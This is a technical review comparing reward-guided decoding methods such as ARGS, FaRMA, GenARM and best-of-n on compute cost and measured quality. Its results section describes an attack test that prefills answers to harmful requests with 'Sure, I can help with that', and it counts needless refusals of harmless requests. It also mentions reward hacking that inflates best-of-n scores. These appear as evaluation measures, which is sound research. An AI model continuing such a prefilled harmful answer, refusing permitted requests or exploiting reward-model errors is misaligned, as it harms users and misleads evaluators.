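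The scorer's predictions also depend on which base model finishes the answers, so in principle, as Rashid and colleagues object, every new base model requires new sample answers and new training. However, Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer trained with one base model still helped when they applied it to another without further training. Its predictions may be wrong for the new model but still rank the candidates usefully.

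### FaRMA: scoring the best continuation

FaRMA, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose in the follow-up paper, gives each prefix the score of its best continuation. The scores have to satisfy

$$V(p) = \max_{v} V(p\,v)$$

for unfinished prefixes, while the scores of complete answers have to fit people's preferences. Training alternates between a loss for each requirement. The authors prove that in the ideal limit the method prefers the token that leads to the best answer, which is the guarantee that PARGS and controlled decoding lack.

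FaRMA also needs less reward-model computation than ARGS, because at each step its reward model processes the prefix once and returns a score for every possible next token, instead of evaluating k separate texts.

A maximum doesn't account for how likely the best continuation is. Suppose that in the two-token example, the base model reached the +2 ending after A only 1% of the time and the −2 ending otherwise. The best reachable reward would still be 2, so FaRMA would still favour A. The RLHF value of A would fall to −1.57, far below B's 0.5. This lower value is right because, even with steering at $\beta = 1$, an answer that began with A would reach the −2 ending 64% of the time. A maximum over many imperfect scores also tends to select those that are mistakenly high, so errors in the reward model may do more damage here than in an average.

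### GenARM: dividing the reward among the tokens

Xu and colleagues build the reward model itself as a language model. In GenARM, the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model, $\pi_r$, assigns to its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers, so nobody has to label prefixes. Every token nevertheless has a score of its own. In one of the authors' illustrations, a model trained on harmlessness data gives high scores to "respect" and "kind" in advice about dealing with people who disagree, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". At each step, decoding combines the two models:

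$$P(v) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,p)\cdot \pi_r(v \mid x,p)^{\beta}$$

This takes one pass through each model per token.

The construction avoids the ambiguity in Rashid and colleagues' theorem. Since the probabilities in $\pi_r$ must add up to 1 at every step, there is only one way to divide the reward of complete answers among their tokens. Xu and colleagues prove that this requirement doesn't reduce expressive power, because any reward function can take this form after subtracting a constant for each prompt. The subtraction leaves the RLHF distribution unchanged.

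But their proof concerns complete answers, and GenARM normalises after every token, as ARGS does. If training recovers the true rewards, $\pi_r$ scores a token by summing $\exp(r)$ over all possible endings, however likely the base model is to write them. In the two-token example, GenARM would choose A 82% of the time if B had a single possible ending, and 31% if B had ten endings, each with a reward of 0.5. The RLHF rule gives 70% in both cases because it weights the endings by their probability under the base model.

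GenARM also needs a reward model built in this form, so it cannot use existing full-sequence reward models. This adds little training time for a developer who would have to train a reward model anyway. In the GenARM paper's comparison, training its reward model took about 4% longer than training an ordinary one of the same size.

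## Choosing between ARGS and best-of-n: cost and measured results

The original experiments left out best-of-n, in which the base model writes n complete answers and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. ARGS uses the reward model at every token, while best-of-n uses it only on finished answers and so avoids the problem of scoring prefixes.

### Selecting whole answers or short blocks

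Every answer that best-of-n returns is one the base model wrote on its own, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was before. Mudgal and colleagues use a related bound on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

$$\text{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound for best-of-n is 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.17 at n = 64. ARGS has no comparable limit, and Xu and colleagues found that it produced gibberish when $w$ was too large.

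The same property limits how much best-of-n can improve on the base model. If the rewards of sampled answers follow a bell curve, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only 2.51. If the base model produces an acceptable answer once in 100 tries, ten tries have a less than 10% chance of including one. ARGS could in principle do better in such cases, because it steers an answer while the base model is still generating it.

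Blockwise controlled decoding, also from Mudgal and colleagues, lies between the two methods. The base model generates K blocks from the same prefix, each M tokens long. A prefix scorer picks the best block, and the process repeats from there until the answer ends. If each block were as long as the whole answer, this would amount to best-of-n.

In a test that rewarded answers only for length, blockwise decoding with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. Length is an unusually easy reward because a program can measure it without error. When Mudgal and colleagues instead used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness and had a larger language model judge the answers, best-of-n did best, choosing by blocks helped substantially, and choosing token by token helped little. Best-of-n also beat blockwise decoding on summarisation. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality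 and drift, which is consistent with unfinished text being hard to score.

### Counting the computation

According to Khanov and colleagues, each ARGS step takes one base-model pass plus k reward-model passes. For a 128-token answer, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Tokens the base model generates | Texts the reward model scores | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, k = 10 | 128 | 1,280 | 128 |
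| Blockwise, K = 6, M = 32 | 768 | 24 | 4 |
| Best-of-10 | 1,280 | 10 | 1 |

The number of scores exaggerates the difference in reward-model work. A reward model that reads from left to right can store its calculations for the prefix, so each ARGS score requires it to process only one new token. That makes 1,280 new tokens in total, the same as reading ten complete answers. If $\rho$ is the size of the reward model divided by the size of the base model, the computation relative to ordinary generation is roughly

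$$\text{ARGS: } 1 + k\rho \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}n\text{: } n + n\rho$$

Rashid and colleagues estimated how much computation token-by-token guidance adds at k = 10, with DeBERTa-v3-large as the reward model. Their estimate was 4.3 times the base model's own computation for GPT2-large and 0.47 times for Llama-2-7b, which is about 20 times larger than the reward model. They estimated that best-of-10 adds 9 times the base model's computation, not counting the scoring of the ten answers.

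By this count, ARGS loses its saving when the reward model is as large as the base model, because it then needs 10 times extra compute. But including the scoring for best-of-10 would raise that method's figure to 19, so ARGS would still need less compute in theory. Its advantage is much smaller in the measured times below.

The estimates of 4.3 and 0.47 are also probably too low. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so adding a token means it must redo its calculations for all the earlier tokens. Scoring one candidate in a 200-token text therefore means processing 200 tokens instead of one. At that length, the extra computation for Llama-2-7b would be about 94 times that of the base model. Best-of-n avoids this because the reward model scores each answer only once. The published estimates would be about right for a left-to-right reward model of the same size.

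### Measured times

Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with OPT-2.7b and k = 10, and increased the reward by 6.8%. That percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. The reward models in their OPT tests had 125 or 350 million parameters, for which the formula above gives about 1.5 or 2.3 times the computation of greedy decoding, so the measured slowdown is plausible. They suggest reducing it by using a smaller reward model or scoring the k candidates in parallel.

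Larger reward models make ARGS much slower. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a base model and a reward model of the same size when they introduced FaRMA in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. On TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation dataset, earlier token-by-token methods averaged 19.4 seconds per summary, while FaRMA took 2.99 seconds because its reward model scores all possible next tokens in one pass.

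| Task | Base model alone | ARGS | FaRMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 answers | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| HH dialogue, 50 answers | 2 | 26 | 5 |
| UltraFeedback, 50 answers | 5 | 48 | 11 |

ARGS took roughly 10 to 16 times as long as the base model alone. The FaRMA paper did not test best-of-n, but generating ten answers one after another would take about 20, 20 and 50 minutes on the three tasks, plus a little time for scoring. ARGS therefore saves no time over best-of-10 on these tasks, except perhaps on UltraFeedback, where the two take about the same time.

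Best-of-n can generate its answers in parallel. A graphics processor spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so it can often extend ten answers at once in little more time than one. ARGS can also score its k candidates together, but it has to run both the language model and the reward model to choose each token before it can start on the next.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* shows the effect in timings of ARGS-greedy at k = 25 and best-of-64, both run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model of the same size. By the formula above, ARGS should need about a fifth of the computation (26 against 128), but on 100 prompts from HH-RLHF it took 212 minutes and best-of-64 took 201. ARGS was faster on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (638 minutes against 1,092), but slower on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam covering many subjects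 (1,455 against 1,293).

If no suitable reward model exists, the compute needed to train one also matters. In the FaRMA paper, training the ARGS reward model for TL;DR took 360 GPU-minutes (90 minutes on four A40s). DPO took 150 minutes on one A40, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For HH dialogue, the ARGS reward model took 516 GPU-minutes and DPO took 152. The model trained with DPO then generated text at normal speed. For a developer starting without a reward model, ARGS can require more compute than DPO in both training and generation. Its advantage is that one reward model can serve several base models.

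### Rewards in a direct comparison

Rashid and colleagues' PARGS paper has the most direct comparison of quality. They used 100 prompts per task, with GPT2-large on TL;DR, Llama-2-7b on HH dialogue, and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The table gives average rewards with standard errors.

| Method | TL;DR | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
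| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not reported | not reported |

(The standard error of 0.01 for controlled decoding is probably a misprint, since the others in that column are around 0.1.)

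Best-of-10 scored higher than ARGS on all three tasks. The gap was 1.14 points on both HH dialogue and UltraFeedback, several times its margin of uncertainty. On TL;DR it was 0.63 points, a little over twice its standard error. However, the paper's sensitivity test gives a different TL;DR average for PARGS, 3.88, at what appear to be the same settings. The paper does not explain the difference.

Best-of-10 needs more computation than ARGS when the reward model is small, but a smaller n may match ARGS. ARGS achieved 73% of best-of-10's gain over top-k sampling on TL;DR, 28% on HH dialogue and 14% on UltraFeedback. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-2 should achieve 37% of best-of-10's gain, best-of-4 67% and best-of-5 76%. By this rough estimate, ARGS falls between best-of-4 and best-of-5 on TL;DR and below best-of-2 on the other two tasks, which suggests that even a very small n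 can compete with ARGS.

The grading may favour best-of-n. The authors graded answers with a full-sequence reward model different from the one they trained for PARGS, but they do not state whether best-of-n also used the grading model to select its answers. If it did, reward hacking may have inflated best-of-n's average reward, and perhaps that of ARGS too. The authors were promoting a rival to ARGS, but they had no obvious reason to favour best-of-n.

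GPT-4's judgments provide a partial check. Rashid and colleagues had it compare PARGS with both ARGS and best-of-10, but not ARGS with best-of-10 directly.

| PARGS against | TL;DR: won / lost | HH dialogue: won / lost | UltraFeedback: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 73% / 27% | 49% / 40% | 42% / 35% |
| Best-of-10 | 55% / 45% | 36% / 53% | 29% / 52% |

PARGS beat ARGS on all three tasks but lost to best-of-10 on two of them, so ARGS would probably have lost to best-of-10 on those two. On the third, TL;DR, the results don't show whether ARGS or best-of-10 is better. Six people also judged 20 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. PARGS won nine of its comparisons with ARGS, lost one and tied ten, but the sample is too small to establish much.

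### Tests with newer models

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* also compares the quality of ARGS-greedy and best-of-64, using measures that do not depend on the reward model. The attack test gives the model a harmful request and starts its answer with "Sure, I can help with that." The refusal test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. Lower is better for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the HH-RLHF answers. The last two rows give the percentage of correct answers.

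| Test | 8B: base | 8B: ARGS | 8B: best-of-64 | 3B: base | 3B: ARGS | 3B: best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, % | 54.0 | 43.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Needless refusals, % | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| HH-RLHF score | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 | 7.66 | 8.09 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge, % | 84.0 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, % | 44.1 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

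With the 8B model, best-of-64 did better than ARGS on all five tests, although the gap on ARC-Challenge is too small to mean much. Best-of-64 prevented nearly twice as many of the attacks that worked on the base model, even though the attack test should suit ARGS, which can steer an answer away from a bad start. With the 3B model and a weaker reward model, the two were close on attacks and HH-RLHF. On MMLU-Pro, ARGS did worse than the base model alone, while best-of-64 did better. A grid search gave an ARGS weight of 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.5 for the other tests, lower than the 1.5 in the original paper.

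The paper also tested a beam search that extends answers in chunks of up to 30 tokens and scores them with an ordinary reward model. With the 8B model, this search scored 8.39 on HH-RLHF, between ARGS and best-of-64, as expected from Mudgal and colleagues' block results. It took 327 minutes, longer than either.

A larger n can make best-of-n less accurate. On MMLU-Pro validation questions, its accuracy rose and then fell as n increased from 2 to 48, while the reward kept rising. A larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model scores too highly. Developers should therefore choose n using a measure other than the reward.

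In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) used the setting of the original ARGS test, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o judge answers to 300 prompts. ARGS won 24.5% of comparisons with DPO and lost 72.1%. It did much worse here than in Khanov and colleagues' comparison with DPO, which used a different dataset, a smaller model and average reward as the measure. ARGS also lost to GenARM, 67.5% to 26.5%.

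Shen and colleagues tested rejection sampling, which draws complete answers until one has a high enough reward, but they did not test best-of-n. Against their own method, ARGS won 21.2% of comparisons, rejection sampling 12.0% and greedy decoding 3.5%. ARGS looks better here than a method that selects whole answers, but the result depends on the acceptance threshold. In the tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rejection sampling scored 8.57 on HH-RLHF and ARGS scored 8.12.

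### When to use each method

Best-of-n is the better default for a developer who already has a full-sequence reward model. It generally gave better answers in the direct tests, and it works with any reward model that can score the finished text, whatever its tokenizer. It does not need logits, so it works with a base model served through a text-only API. It suits hardware with enough memory to generate several answers at once, and tasks where the base model produces a good answer reasonably often.

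ARGS makes most sense when the reward model is much smaller than the base model and processes text from left to right. With a reward model one twentieth of the base model's size and k = 10, ARGS needs about 1.5 times the computation of ordinary generation, compared with 2.1 times for best-of-2 and 10.5 times for best-of-10. The difference matters most on a busy server with no spare capacity to generate answers in parallel. ARGS can also show each token as soon as it is chosen, whereas best-of-n has to finish and score every answer before showing anything.

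Blockwise decoding is a reasonable compromise for long answers that must start appearing quickly, since the user waits for only one block at a time, but it needs a scorer that can evaluate unfinished text. None of these tests compares ARGS with best-of-n at equal running time across a range of n, so a developer who cares about speed would need to time ARGS on the intended hardware and compare it with best-of-n at the largest n that fits in the same time.
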